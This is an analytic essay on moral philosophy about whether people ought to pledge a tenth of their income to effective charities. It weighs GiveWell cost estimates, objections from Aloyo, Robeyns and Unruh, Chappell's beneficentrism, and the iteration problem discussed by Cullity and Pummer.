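GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates the cost of saving a life through each of the four programmes it recommends. Saving a life costs about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their infants, and $5,500 through mosquito nets. At those prices, a gift of $4,000 saves between 0.7 and 1.1 lives on average. If the woman gave that much every year for 35 years and costs stayed the same, she would save between 25 and 40 people.

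These figures are averages for grants made between 2022 and 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. Individual grants vary a good deal. In March 2024, for example, GiveWell funded malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and about $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell says its estimates are often highly uncertain, and it expects costs to rise because it funds the best opportunities first.

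A dollar is also worth far more to a poor person than to the donor. GiveWell assumes that people who receive cash transfers live on $2.15 a day, or about $785 a year at 2017 prices. On the logarithmic curve, a dollar is worth roughly 50 times as much to them as to someone on $40,000, or nearer 40 times after allowing for inflation since 2017. GiveWell also often requires a programme to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Multiplying the two ratios gives several hundred to one, so even if the chapter's estimate of the donor's loss were ten times too low, recipients would still gain far more than the donor lost.

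But that comparison shows only that the gift is worth making, which Singer's argument had already established for gifts far larger than a tenth. The case for the pledge also depends on showing that giving a tenth is a small sacrifice for the giver.

The benefit would also shrink if many people followed the principle. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026. It expects the grants aimed mainly at reducing deaths to save about 86,000 lives. In a post on the same results, GiveWell (2026) says that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. Even if all those deaths could be prevented for $5,500 each, the total cost would be only about $24 billion. The $612 billion that the authors hope to raise from Americans is about 25 times as much. Donors would run out of lives to save at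 that price long before they had spent it all, and would then have to fund less urgent or more difficult work. GiveWell's cost estimates apply to one additional donor when most other people give very little.

### The school secretary

Aloyo's main objection is that a tenth is a heavy sacrifice for some of the people the principle covers. His example is a secretary at a New York City school who takes home $40,000 a year, or $3,333 a month, and would have to give $333 of that each month. In 2019 a one-bedroom apartment in the city typically cost about $2,700 a month. Infant care at a centre costs about $15,000 a year in New York State, and about half of American graduates under 30 have student debt. If the secretary has no savings, one illness could ruin him financially. Aloyo suspects that even Singer's moderate principle might not require the tithe, since many people reasonably think that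 being able to save a little is morally significant.

Rent and childcare alone would come to $47,400 in the example, so the secretary couldn't live this way even if he gave nothing. A real person in his position would share a flat, live with family or move somewhere cheaper, and Aloyo accepts that he could. But once someone has made those economies, another $333 a month may be very hard to find. Suppose the secretary has cut all his essential costs to $32,400, the price of the apartment alone. He then has $7,600 left for everything else, and the tithe would take more than half of it.

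Aloyo considers three replies the authors could make. One is that a duty may require a larger sacrifice when more is at stake, as they say elsewhere in the chapter, and that a life is worth more than a comfortable flat. This may justify asking the secretary to give, but the authors would be conceding that giving is hard for him, and they wanted a principle to which the demandingness objection doesn't apply at all.

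A better reply is to compare people with others in their own area, so that only the better-off half of New Yorkers would owe a tenth. Aloyo agrees that this would deal with his example.

The authors could also say that the secretary is exempt because his living costs are unusually high. Aloyo doubts that they meant this, since their $612 billion estimate seems to assume that few people are exempt. If they did mean it, he thinks the principle is too vague to follow, because "most" of the better-off half could mean anything from just over a quarter of the population to nearly half. The vagueness also makes it easy for people, even surgeons, to excuse themselves by thinking that the duty is meant for someone richer. Aloyo cites research by Jonathan Berman and colleagues showing that people overestimate how much spare money those richer than themselves feel they have.

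Aloyo doesn't discuss what may be the simplest reply, which is that the principle is about most people in the better-off half, so it can be true even if there are many hard cases. To refute it, he would have to show that giving a tenth is a serious burden for about half of the people in that group, and he hasn't. But this reply makes the principle much less useful to the secretary, because he learns only what most people with his income owe, not what he owes.

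### The same share for everyone

Aloyo compares the secretary with a surgeon who takes home $300,000 and spends $60,000 a year on basic living expenses. After giving away $30,000, she still has $210,000 to spend as she likes. The secretary may have to rearrange his life to give a tenth, but the surgeon would hardly have to change hers. Aloyo thinks it unfair to set the same minimum for both.

He also cites the logarithmic relation between income and happiness to argue that the surgeon would remain happy after giving much more. But if that relation holds, giving a tenth reduces the surgeon's and the secretary's happiness by the same amount, so the flat rate would be fair. To defend his objection, he needs a different explanation of why the secretary loses more.

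His budgets suggest one. If well-being depends on the logarithm of the money left after essentials, the secretary's gift takes $4,000 out of $7,600, and ln(1 − 4,000/7,600) is about −0.75. The surgeon's takes $30,000 out of $240,000, and ln(1 − 30,000/240,000) is about −0.13. By this measure, the secretary gives up more than five times as much as the surgeon. But the result depends heavily on what counts as essential. If the secretary's essentials cost $20,000 of her $40,000 income, her loss is about 0.22, less than twice the surgeon's. So the case against a flat rate is strong for people with little to spare, but much weaker for people with the same income and lower costs.

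Defenders of the pledge could answer that a tenth is only a minimum, and that the surgeon may owe more. This is true, but it doesn't help the secretary. If the minimum is unfair, it is because it is too high for him, regardless of what more the surgeon owes.

### Wealth

The principle also ignores what people own. Aloyo imagines someone with $100 billion in property and an account that pays no interest. She has no income, so she would owe nothing. The case is unrealistic, as he admits, but people with valuable shares can become much richer every year while receiving little income from them. (Giving What We Can's optional wealth pledge deals with part of this problem.)

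Taxes can widen the difference. Warren Buffett reported paying about 17 percent of his income in tax, and estimated that his employees paid 36 percent on average. If they all gave away a tenth of what remained, Buffett would keep about 75 percent of his income and his employees about 58 percent.

Savings also affect how risky it is to give. White Americans have on average about six times as much wealth as Black Americans, largely because of slavery and later discrimination. Two people may earn the same salary and pay the same rent, but the one without savings could lose her home if she lost her job. Aloyo concludes that it is unfair to ask both to give the same share of their income.

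This is a good reason to count savings. The history may not matter separately, because a principle that counts savings already requires less of anyone who has none, whatever the reason. If past injustice also gives some people a claim on others' money, that claim seems to be for compensation, which people could owe even if they had no duty of beneficence.

### A progressive alternative

Aloyo would replace the 10 percent standard with a principle of progressive giving, under which everyone ought to give at least the share of their wealth, time or other resources that they could give up with an easy or very easy sacrifice. A sacrifice is easy if the donor could generally go on living about as well as before.

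Following Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith, Aloyo judges the size of a sacrifice mainly by how it would affect a reasonable person. They imagine a miser who is distraught at giving away a little money, and a doctor who happily spends her life treating poor people in difficult conditions. If only feelings counted, the miser would have made the greater sacrifice. Aloyo still gives some weight to how donors feel, partly to check whether a list of supposed losses has left out something that matters to people.

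He offers sample rates for the surgeon and describes them as guidelines:

| After-tax income | Rate | Gift from this band |
|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 0 percent | $0 |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 10 percent | $2,500 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | 20 percent | $15,000 |
| $150,000 to $300,000 | One third | $50,000 |

She would give $67,500, or 22.5 percent, and keep more than $19,000 a month. Each rate applies only to the money within its band, as with income tax, so she keeps part of anything extra she earns. The secretary might give nothing while he has debts and childcare to pay for, or a few percent if he were free of debt and shared a modest flat. Jeff Bezos could give away 99 percent of his wealth and remain a billionaire. People with very little could help in other ways. Aloyo suggests that a destitute person in rural Kenya might contribute sugar cane to a sale that raises money for a student's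 school fees.

This seems fairer than a flat tenth, particularly at the extremes. But Aloyo's definition and his sample rates conflict in the case of the woman on $40,000. Giving $4,000 would be an easy sacrifice by his definition, since she could live almost exactly as before, but at his rates she would give nothing, because all her income falls in the first band. The rates seem designed for people with the secretary's expenses, and they exempt many people who could easily give.

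Aloyo also claims that his principle gives clearer guidance, because under it people who can't afford a tenth should consider a smaller amount, and because it could be the basis of an online calculator that takes account of rent, debt, childcare and savings. A calculator would help, but someone would still have to decide what counts as easy. Berman's finding is a problem here too, since a surgeon who believes that only bankers have money to spare will overestimate how hard her own sacrifice is.

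The best defence of the 10 percent pledge may be that a tenth is easy to remember and announce, so it might raise more money than a fairer but more complicated rule. Aloyo replies that nobody has tested this, and that one billionaire who gives $1 billion contributes as much as 250,000 secretaries who each give $4,000.

If everyone complied, Singer's sliding scale would by his calculation raise $618 billion a year, almost the same as the authors' $612 billion. His scale takes far more from the very rich and only about $500 from the woman on $40,000. Which rule would do more good therefore depends largely on whether it is easier to persuade a few very rich people to give away up to half their incomes or millions of ordinary earners to give a tenth.

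## What is moderate beneficentrism?

The school secretary is a problem for MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord because they claim that most people with his income have a duty to give a particular share of it. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, leaves out the duty and the share. In his blog post *Beneficentrism* (2021), he coined the word for the view that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important". The general welfare is how well everyone's life goes, including strangers'.

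Chappell thinks philosophers spend too much time on the most controversial parts of utilitarianism, the claims that we may harm some people for the greater good and that we must always do as much good as possible. He argues that almost everything the theory implies in practice follows from the much weaker claim that it is really important to help others, which every sensible moral view should share.

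Chappell's revised version, *Beneficentrism* (2022), makes clear that this holds "however distant or different from us they may be". It also extends the definition to say that promoting the general welfare "should be amongst one's central life projects". This second change matters more because it adds a claim about how to live. Someone could accept the 2021 definition, agree that malaria is terrible, and do nothing about it.

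### What the view allows and what it rules out

Beneficentrism is compatible with most of what people say against utilitarianism. A beneficentrist may believe any of the following:

- It is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five others.
- Parents may put their own children first. Chappell told a reader that he had in mind impartial help in one part of life and strong favouritism in others, such as raising a family.
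- Things other than welfare matter for their own sake, perhaps justice or great art, so long as they don't "implausibly swamp" its importance.
- Some good deeds are supererogatory, so a person may do less good than she could without acting wrongly.

Beneficentrism requires caring about how many people one helps. If two programmes cost the same, but one prevents ten deaths and the other prevents one, a donor with no preference between them is not a beneficentrist, however warmly she feels about both. Chappell mentions the saying attributed to Stalin, that one death is a tragedy and a million deaths are a statistic, as an example of the attitude he rejects.

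Chappell (2019) takes a firmer position in *Overriding Virtue*, arguing that beneficence by itself always favours saving many distant people over a few nearby ones, other things being equal, although beneficence isn't all that matters morally. A mother who saves her own child instead of two strangers can therefore be acting well, but out of love or parental duty rather than beneficence. The 2021 definition is looser, since it allows someone to think that helping strangers is deeply important and still believe that beneficence itself gives a little extra weight to neighbours.

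### Important, not obligatory

Singer concluded that people who buy clothes they don't need are doing wrong. Chappell says he is making no claim about obligation. He argues that we should care about things in proportion to their importance, and that other people's lives are very important. He thinks the usual talk of obligations and permissions encourages people to ask only whether they have met the minimum, when a good person would want to know what is worth doing.

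It may seem that a view without obligations can't tell anyone what to do. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, answers that there can be better and worse choices even among acts that go beyond duty. Suppose the woman on $40,000 has no duty to give anything, and decides to give $4,000 anyway. If she picks a charity that achieves a tenth of what another would, she has made a kind of mistake. Nobody is entitled to reproach her for it, and she still deserves praise, though less than she could have had. Chappell does allow criticism in extreme cases, such as a gift that wastes an enormous opportunity or a fairly wealthy person who gives nothing at all. (His theory of willpower satisficing is a separate attempt to say when people deserve blame.)

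This approach can win over people who reject every version of Singer's principle. Ryan Davis (2024) denies that we have any duty to aid others unless we have voluntarily accepted one, yet he calls effective altruists "moral heroes". Amod Lele's *In defence of moral laxity* (2024) holds that we must promote the welfare of family, friends, colleagues and perhaps neighbours, and that helping anyone else is supererogatory. Lele raised this as an objection to Chappell, but found little left to disagree with after Chappell replied by playing down obligation.

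The agreement may not mean much, though, because many people call someone a hero without any intention of joining him. Chappell's 2022 definition requires more than admiration, and it is not obvious that Davis or Lele would accept that further requirement.

Unlike moderate beneficentrism, the very weak principle of sacrifice sets a minimum, which a person can fall short of or meet and be finished with. A surgeon who has given $30,000 out of $300,000 has met it, even if she gave resentfully. On Chappell's view, her next $30,000 would also be very much worth giving, and she would be missing something if she gave the first $30,000 without caring what became of it. The secretary no longer has to work out whether he belongs to the "most" who owe a tenth. He has good reason to give what he can manage, and to give more if his rent falls.

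Chappell's view is also much harder to refute. If giving a tenth were a real hardship for most middle-class people, the very weak principle would be false, but it would still be important to help others. However, his view doesn't let him say that a person who gives 1 percent owes more.

### A request for part of a life

Moderate beneficentrism is what Chappell asks of people in practice, which is to make the efficient promotion of the impartial good one of their life projects. He doesn't ask that it govern the others. He sometimes describes a person as having "subagents" with different roles. The woman on $40,000 is a singer, a friend and a saver as well as a donor. As a donor, she should compare charities impartially and choose the one that does the most good, but she need not weigh a friend's birthday present against mosquito nets.

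Many objections to impartiality assume that it must apply to everything a person does. Williams's integrity objection, for example, has little force against someone who applies impartial reasoning to a limited part of her money and time and keeps the rest for her commitments.

The 10% Pledge fits moderate beneficentrism very well. Members give a tenth of their income to impartial purposes and may spend the rest as they like. Chappell ended his 2021 post by suggesting that readers who wanted beneficence to be more central to their lives consider taking the pledge.

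Moderate beneficentrism does not single out 10 percent as the right amount to give. Giving 8 or 15 percent could equally be a serious project. Berg (2024) reports that William MacAskill himself says no stopping point is philosophically privileged and treats 10 percent as a chosen target.

The view also doesn't require the project to consist of donations. *Beneficence Beyond Charity: Earning as Giving* (Brennan 2025) questions the common assumption that people fulfil duties to strangers mainly by donating or volunteering, and its subtitle suggests paid work as an alternative. Chappell could agree that a nurse or a vaccine researcher may do more for strangers at work than through any donation. But a useful job doesn't by itself show that someone has made other people's welfare one of her projects, since she may have taken it for the salary. It also doesn't settle what she could achieve with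 her money.

The pledge is also a public promise that lasts for decades, and a person needs some further reason to make one, such as expecting her enthusiasm to fade or hoping her example will persuade friends. A beneficentrist who trusts herself and dislikes publicity could give the same amount every year without signing anything. A religious believer could satisfy the pledge by tithing to an effective charity out of obedience alone, without being a beneficentrist.

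### Is it a front for utilitarianism?

Some critics think this moderation is a motte-and-bailey trick, in which someone promotes a bold claim most of the time, retreats to an obvious one when anybody objects, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has left. The name comes from medieval castles, which often had a bailey, a pleasant yard that was hard to defend, and a motte, a mound with a cramped tower where people retreated when attackers came.

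A commenter on *In defence of effective altruism*, a 2023 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called effective altruism a classic motte-and-bailey, with one interpretation that is sensible but "utterly banal". On this account, beneficentrism is the motte, and the bailey would be something like full utilitarianism or the movement's more unusual priorities.

Chappell answers that effective altruists openly ask for the modest thing, and that it is the critics who replace it with an extreme view that is easier to attack. Some critics have accused the movement of holding that every sentient being has the same moral claim on every other, which would make loyalty to family or country impossible. Chappell points out that even utilitarianism doesn't imply this, because beings with different interests can have different claims. He suspects that people change the subject because they don't want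 to admit that they would prefer to keep more than 90 percent of their income. That may be true of some critics, but it is a guess about their motives and doesn't show that they are wrong.

He is more convincing about banality. Most Americans give very little, so even if everyone agrees that helping strangers is very important, few act on it. An obvious claim is worth repeating when most people ignore it, just as doctors keep telling patients to exercise.

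Chappell suggests testing a motte-and-bailey charge by asking whether the person making the argument is satisfied if you accept the modest view, and whether their recommendations depend on the extreme one.

Suppose the woman on $40,000 takes the 10% Pledge, gives her $4,000 to malaria prevention and spends the rest on her flat, her savings and her choir. Giving What We Can counts her as a full member, even though it also offers the Further Pledge to people who want to give more. Chappell says he would be satisfied if more people accepted beneficentrism and acted on it, so her pledge seems to meet the standard of moderate beneficentrism.

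However, the result depends on what "satisfied" means. Chappell also told a reader that the more central a project beneficence is in someone's life, the better, and he personally believes that we always have most reason to do as much good as we can. He would be pleased with the woman's decision but wouldn't think it the best one available to her. Singer is a harder case, because he publicly recommends much less than he thinks people owe. A critic could fairly say that he has a bailey, but he has never concealed it, and the charge usually implies dishonesty.

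The pledge does not depend on an extreme view. The case for the woman's gift is that it will probably save about one life, that saving a life matters enormously, and that she will hardly miss the money. A Kantian, a Catholic or a follower of Ross could accept all three points. None of these points implies that she may harm anyone or that she must give until she is poor.

The pledge does need one claim beyond the 2021 definition. Members promise to give where their money will do the most good, so they can't split the tenth between malaria medicine and the local opera house just because they enjoy opera. That requires something like Chappell's 2019 view that beneficence, within its own domain, aims to do as much good as possible. Richard Miller, who defends gifts to opera, would reject that view. The pledge therefore depends on a disputed claim about how to choose between charities, but the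 claim is much weaker than utilitarianism.

In *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair raises a related doubt about how far effective altruism can be defended without controversial moral theory, as Theron Pummer tries to do in *The Rules of Rescue*. But Pummer wants to show that people are sometimes morally required to help effectively, so he has to explain when a person's own interests excuse her. Chappell argues only that it is better if people help effectively, and can therefore leave that question open.

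Not all of the movement's other recommendations follow so easily from the importance of helping others. Some effective altruists give mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction, and one common argument for doing so is that it would allow enormous numbers of future people to exist. Many people who think it is very important to help others deny that creating a happy person helps anyone. Chappell argues against this view, but the case for creating future people depends on those arguments, which go well beyond the claim that it is important to help others. Critics of these priorities are therefore sometimes objecting to a controversial claim that some effective altruists do rely on. But they are mistaken if they treat an objection to this use of the money as an objection to giving a tenth of one's income to malaria prevention.

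### Is the view too thin to guide anyone?

If beneficentrism is so easy to accept, it may not be very informative. Readers of Chappell's post asked whether half an hour of volunteering a week would make beneficence a "central life project", and whether someone who spent twenty minutes in a soup kitchen could claim to be promoting the general welfare. Chappell replied that he had left the phrase vague on purpose. He didn't want to draw attention to the minimum, because he doesn't think people should aim for it.

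Moderate beneficentrism gives guidance about how to help, which makes the soup kitchen case less of a problem than it appears. A beneficentrist who volunteers there for twenty minutes has to ask whether she could use that time to help more people, or help them more. If she could earn $15 in that time and send it to a programme that gives children vitamin A, she has a reason to consider doing so, and she can't dismiss the comparison because she likes the soup kitchen. She may still volunteer for the company, but then she is partly pursuing a different project.

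Moderate beneficentrism gives much less guidance about how much to help. One reader pointed out that a person who gives 1 percent of her income to a very effective animal charity may do more good than someone who gives 10 percent to the charities most people think of first. He suggested that Chappell insist on impartiality and drop the requirement that helping be a central project. This would make the view easier to apply, but a millionaire who gave $50 a year to one excellent charity would then satisfy it.

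Noggle's account of what it takes to have a project is more helpful here. We can tell that someone who gives $50 out of $1 million has not made other people's welfare a central project, even if we can't name the sum at which she would have. The woman on $40,000 clearly has made it one if she gives $4,000. If she gives $1,000, it is hard to say, and Chappell would probably tell her that she is asking the wrong question. But someone setting up a standing order needs an amount, which she has to find outside the view.

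### Can other commitments crowd it out?

A commenter on the 2021 post raised a different worry. People have limited time and energy for things other than themselves, and other values may use it all up. Many care more about fighting oppression than about preventing accidents or disease. The commenter imagines an attacker throwing a rock at one person while another rock happens to fall towards someone else. You have a shield and can protect only one of them. The commenter suspects that many people would choose the victim of the attack.

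A beneficentrist can make the same choice, since the view allows other values to count. But she can't give wrongdoing so much weight that the size of the harm no longer matters. If the thrown rock would leave a bruise and the falling rock would kill, she should protect the person threatened by the falling rock. Someone who knows she could help prevent children from dying of malaria, but spends her whole charitable budget on minor injustices at home, makes a similar mistake.

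Chappell considers Americans who think they should protect other Americans from racism before they protect Nigerians from malaria, even if fighting malaria would do more for people's well-being. He doubts that local justice takes priority. But he suggests that those who think it does could compromise by meeting their special obligations first and then helping others as effectively as they can.

The compromise works only if special obligations are limited. Chappell assumes they are, but often they aren't. Suppose the woman's mother falls ill and home care costs $6,000 a year, the most the woman could have given without much loss. It would be strange to say that she abandoned beneficence by paying for the care. People set aside the novels they are writing when they have a baby, and we don't conclude that writing was never one of their projects. But if the care ends and she keeps finding other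 prior claims on the money, her friends could reasonably doubt that strangers' welfare was ever one of her projects.

Donating money also need not reduce the time someone has for other causes. An activist who spends four evenings a week on police reform has few evenings left for anything else, but a standing order to a malaria charity takes up none of them. Crowding out is therefore a more serious problem for people with little money to spare than for people who are merely busy.

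Chappell has suggested bluntly asking anyone who puts another value ahead of welfare whether they really think it is more important than saving and improving lives. This is a good question for a foundation choosing between a museum wing and a vaccination programme, but a risky one for a moderate to rely on. If the woman asked it before every choir practice, she would have to leave the choir, and moderate beneficentrism was supposed to let her stay. She can stay only if she doesn't have to justify each part of her life by comparing it with a rescue.

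### Robeyns and the choice of recipients

Ingrid Robeyns, a political philosopher known for arguing that nobody should be extremely rich, supports giving 10 percent but doesn't accept the usual advice about where to give. In *Some thoughts on charitable donations*, Robeyns (2025) calls it "truly admirable" to give 10 percent consistently, and hopes that people who write about doing so will change social norms. (In a reply to a reader, she objects to 10 percent as a rule for everyone, on much the same grounds as Aloyo.) She then explains why she gives her own money elsewhere.

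She increasingly gives to political causes, including Amnesty International, investigative journalists, and a group of activist shareholders who pressure oil companies. She says nobody can calculate how many lives such gifts save, but she doesn't see why they should be any less critical than mosquito nets. Chappell replies to this kind of argument in a 2023 paper. If the total evidence suggests that political work does more good than the alternatives, effective altruists should fund it; otherwise, even its supporters have no grounds for calling it the better choice. Evidence here includes history and informed judgement as well as controlled trials.

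In principle, this removes the disagreement, because Robeyns could take the 10% Pledge and give the whole tenth to journalists if she sincerely believed that this would do the most good. But in practice, a donor who compares a charity that has a published cost per life saved with a newspaper that has no such figure will probably trust the number, even if she knows she should allow for what it leaves out. Chappell replies that if this bias does harm, people who want to do the most good should correct for it. He adds that effective altruists already fund work on extinction risks, whose value is just as hard to measure. That funding shows that they can tolerate uncertainty, but not that they have correctly judged the value of supporting democracy.

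Robeyns thinks few ways of improving welfare directly are better than giving money to very poor people without conditions. She was impressed by a basic income experiment in Otjivero, a village in Namibia, and by later research on cash transfers. This puts her close to effective altruists, although GiveWell often requires programmes to be much more cost-effective than cash transfers. She and GiveWell differ over the evidence, and more research could reduce that difference.

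Robeyns's last reason is more fundamental. Effective altruists advise donors to ignore personal ties to the recipient. Robeyns agrees that donors shouldn't choose where to give based on their own pleasure, but she thinks people also give to show support for what others do and for the kind of society they want. She gives the example of a street doctor in a country with supposedly decent health care who appeals online for money to treat a homeless man whom the system has failed. People who donate pay for his treatment and also show the government that they object to this failure.

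If the message leads to better care for homeless people, an impartial donor should count that as a further benefit. But Robeyns seems to think the gift would be worth making as an act of citizenship even if the government ignored the message. A moderate beneficentrist can agree. She can give to the street doctor as a citizen and to malaria prevention as an impartial donor, though only the second gift would count towards a promise to do the most good. But she can't let gifts to people she knows or sympathises with entirely replace the impartial project.

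Robeyns also warns donors not to wait for the perfect cause, because they may end up giving nothing. This is sensible, particularly for the wealthy donors whose advisers she met at a conference. It is less of a worry for someone with $4,000, who can read GiveWell's recommendations in an afternoon.

### Unruh and the size of the stakes

Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, disputes the claim that we ought to do much more good rather than less when a great deal is at stake and doing so requires little sacrifice. Chappell considers this claim almost undeniable. Unruh's chapter, *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, appears in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

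Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue for a strong version of that view in the same book. One of their premises, the stakes-sensitivity principle, says that we ought to choose an option close to the best when our options differ greatly in value, none involves a serious wrong such as killing, and our own interests at stake are comparatively minor.

Unruh replies that this assumes an unlimited duty to do good, restricted only by our own interests. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), W. D. Ross believed in such a duty, restricted only by our other duties, but other deontologists can hold that the duty to help is itself limited. Unruh, who takes this view, thinks people must help others often enough, but beyond that they need not choose the option that is best for others, even when it wouldn't require much sacrifice.

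Chappell's response, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, uses a variation on Singer's pond. A child is drowning, and your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. You choose not to press it, explaining that you are committed to the cause of music and saving the child wouldn't have advanced it. Nobody would think this decent. Chappell then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only the first button you press will work. Some people may now think it is acceptable to choose the arts. But if the other button would prevent a genocide instead of one death, choosing the arts is plainly indecent again.

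The genocide case is convincing, and it is hard to explain without admitting that the stakes matter. The single-button case is less decisive against Unruh, because she wrote about choices that don't require much sacrifice, and Chappell replaces these with choices that require none. She could also accept a separate duty of easy rescue and claim latitude only over which larger causes to support. Chappell suspects that she may grant some reason to do the most good, one that can justify an act without requiring it. He thinks it would be a mistake to ignore such a reason, since a good person deciding where to give doesn't aim to do only the minimum required.

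Unruh anticipates this argument. If helping people now and helping people in the future both go beyond duty, she writes, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make, since each is just one way of fulfilling an imperfect duty. Chappell finds this puzzling because he doesn't think fulfilling the duty is the whole aim. They are partly answering different questions, since Unruh asks what we can require of one another and Chappell asks what someone who cares about others would choose.

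One of Chappell's readers raises a different objection, from Andreas Mogensen. When the stakes are very high because an enormous number of people would each gain a little, the total gain may make an outcome better without giving us a correspondingly strong reason to bring it about. Chappell doubts this, since it would be odd to think you ought to do something while hoping that you fail. The objection matters most for claims about the distant future. It hardly affects gifts to prevent malaria, because each person they save would otherwise die.

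The exchange also complicates Chappell's reply to the motte-and-bailey charge. Unruh calls her target "constrained utilitarianism" and describes it as the view that beneficence always creates a duty to help unless some personal interest outweighs it. Chappell says he would prefer to call this view beneficentrism. But it is much stronger than the claim that helping others is deeply important, and a critic could point to it as the bailey. His best defence is that he means "ought" in the sense of what a good person would decide, and that his own example concerns how people direct money they have set aside for philanthropy. On that reading, the stakes-sensitivity principle would govern where the woman sends her $4,000 but not how much she gives. But its wording doesn't limit it to money she has already decided to give. If a stranger's life counts as very high stakes and her choir as a comparatively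 minor interest, the principle implies that she ought to give up the choir too.

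## If Singer's argument is sound, why stop at 10 percent?

After the woman on $40,000 has sent $4,000 to a malaria charity, she still has about $2,000 to spend on things she would hardly miss, and each $1,000 she gave would be as likely as before to save someone's life. If that was reason enough to give the first $1,000, it seems to be reason enough to give the fifth. Philosophers call this the iteration problem. It arises for anyone who thinks that helping strangers is sometimes a duty and that the duty has a limit.

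### The argument from repetition

1. Before she gave anything, the woman had a duty to give $1,000, because it would do a great deal of good at little cost to her. (Someone who thinks giving is good but never a duty can deny this.)
2. After she has given $4,000, another $1,000 would do about as much good and still cost her little. (A moderate can deny this if the next gift would take something important from her.)
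3. What she has already given does not weaken her duty to help the next person. (A moderate can deny this by counting the cost of all her gifts together.)
4. So she has a duty to give another $1,000.
5. The same reasoning applies after every gift, until one more would itself be a serious loss.
6. So she has a duty to give far more than 10 percent.

At 10 percent, step 2 is hard to deny, because malaria charities could still help more people and she could still give up more takeaways. After two more gifts, she would have to start cutting into her trip and her choir. The problem of small gifts, which the moderate principle also faced, makes it hard to justify stopping even there, since giving another ten dollars would never seem like much of a sacrifice.

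Like Singer's argument, this one does not depend on utilitarianism. Cullity (2009) points out in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* that it needs only the claim that we must help when our own loss would be trivial and the other person's catastrophic. People who give their own interests much more weight than other people's can accept that claim, so they face the problem too.

A little arithmetic shows why extra weight does not lead to 10 percent. Suppose an extra dollar is worth *k*/*y* to someone with income *y*, as on the logarithmic curve, and would do an amount of good *G* for someone else. If she may count her own interests *M* times over, she may stop giving when

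*M* × *k*/*y* = *G*, which means *y* = *Mk*/*G*

For the woman to stop at $36,000, *M* has to be exactly 10 percent below the weight that would excuse her from giving anything. It is hard to see what could justify such a precise figure. Under the same *M*, someone with $300,000 would also stop at $36,000, after giving away 88 percent.

### Counting the cost as a whole

Cullity denies step 3. He contrasts an iterative approach, in which we treat each person in need as though that person were the first, with an aggregative approach, in which we consider the total sacrifice someone makes by helping. On the aggregative approach, the woman considers how a lifetime of giving would affect her, and the total can be too much to ask even if no single gift is.

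Cullity does not adopt this approach just because it is easier on donors. His 2004 book, *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, first makes a good case against it. As Brand-Ballard explains in a review of the book, Cullity holds that my reason to help a person is that he needs help, and my having helped others yesterday does not meet his need. If I put all the needy together and ask what I owe the group, I lose sight of them as separate people.

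His reply is a fuller version of his argument that a morality without options contradicts itself. It starts from the principle that if it would be wrong for you to have something, your interest in having it can't give me a duty to help you get it. If you are cold and the only coat belongs to someone else, your being cold doesn't oblige me to hand it to you.

Cullity then points out that we do have duties to help people get ordinary good things. It would be wrong of me not to bother passing on information that would reunite you with a dear friend. Friendships, achievements and pleasures are also much of what makes it good for you to stay alive, so they help to explain my duty to save your life. The principle about reasons implies that it can't be wrong for you to pursue these things. It isn't wrong for me either, then, unless there is some relevant difference between us.

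The repetition argument moves from the duty to save lives to the conclusion that it is wrong for the woman to keep her choir. Cullity concludes that nobody can consistently accept both the duty and that conclusion. He thinks she may refuse if her total sacrifice would be large enough that other people could have a duty to help her avoid it. He allows that morality can require a great sacrifice on other grounds, such as a promise or the needs of one's own child.

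The relevant difference between the giver and the person she helps may be money. A child in Borno who survives malaria and grows up to love music need not be neglecting anyone she could have saved, whereas the woman on $40,000 is. Someone who accepts Singer's strong principle can therefore approve of the child's pleasures and still object to the woman's. Cullity answers that we also have duties to help people who are well off. He thinks it could be wrong, for example, not to bother to help someone who will otherwise miss a flight. But a supporter of the strong principle might give up that duty without much regret.

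Brand-Ballard attacks the principle about reasons. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, and you own some of them but stole the rest. Perhaps the theft means I should leave the bag where it is, but it only outweighs the reason to retrieve your own diamonds; your interest in them is still a reason. Similarly, a drowning man may have been less generous than he should have been, but the life he would go on to enjoy is still a reason to save him. Nothing outweighs that reason, because letting him drown would not make anyone more generous. Brand-Ballard thinks the extreme view implies at most that we should save more generous people first.

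One of Cullity's examples meets part of this objection. Comfort is not wrong in itself, but if you can be comfortable only by breaking a serious promise, your comfort gives me no duty to help you break it. The cases differ, though, because you may keep the promise if I refuse to help, while a man left to drown can no longer give. Brand-Ballard's objection therefore seems to succeed. If it does, Cullity has not shown that the extreme view undermines itself, though it may still be right to judge sacrifices as a whole.

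In any case, the aggregative approach would not support stopping at 10 percent. *Requirement* (2004), the chapter in which Cullity draws practical conclusions, defends some personal spending, rules out other spending, and calls the result "not puritanical" but still demanding. It would probably let the woman keep her choir, trip and savings. It is much less likely to protect things she would hardly miss, so she would owe about $6,000, or 15 percent.

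### A tenth as the minimum

A defender of the pledge can also accept the whole argument, and treat a tenth as only the minimum that people owe.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the minimum is a tenth. If the woman owes $6,000, then she owes at least $4,000, but she also owes at least $400. Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, treats the figure as a rough starting point. He argues in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) that considerations of cost and autonomy permit us to pursue our own plans, but that many of us must still provide as much help over our lives as we would if we were effective altruists. According to Berg's *Why Ten Percent?* (2023), Pummer uses 10 percent as the lifetime requirement for someone who gives as effectively as possible, and accepts that it will be considerably lower or higher for many people.

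### Better and worse without a threshold

Scalar consequentialists reject step 1 because they think acts are only better or worse than one another, never duties. They therefore don't have to say how much giving duty requires. The drawback is that they can't say it is wrong to walk past the child in the pond, only that it is much worse than wading in.

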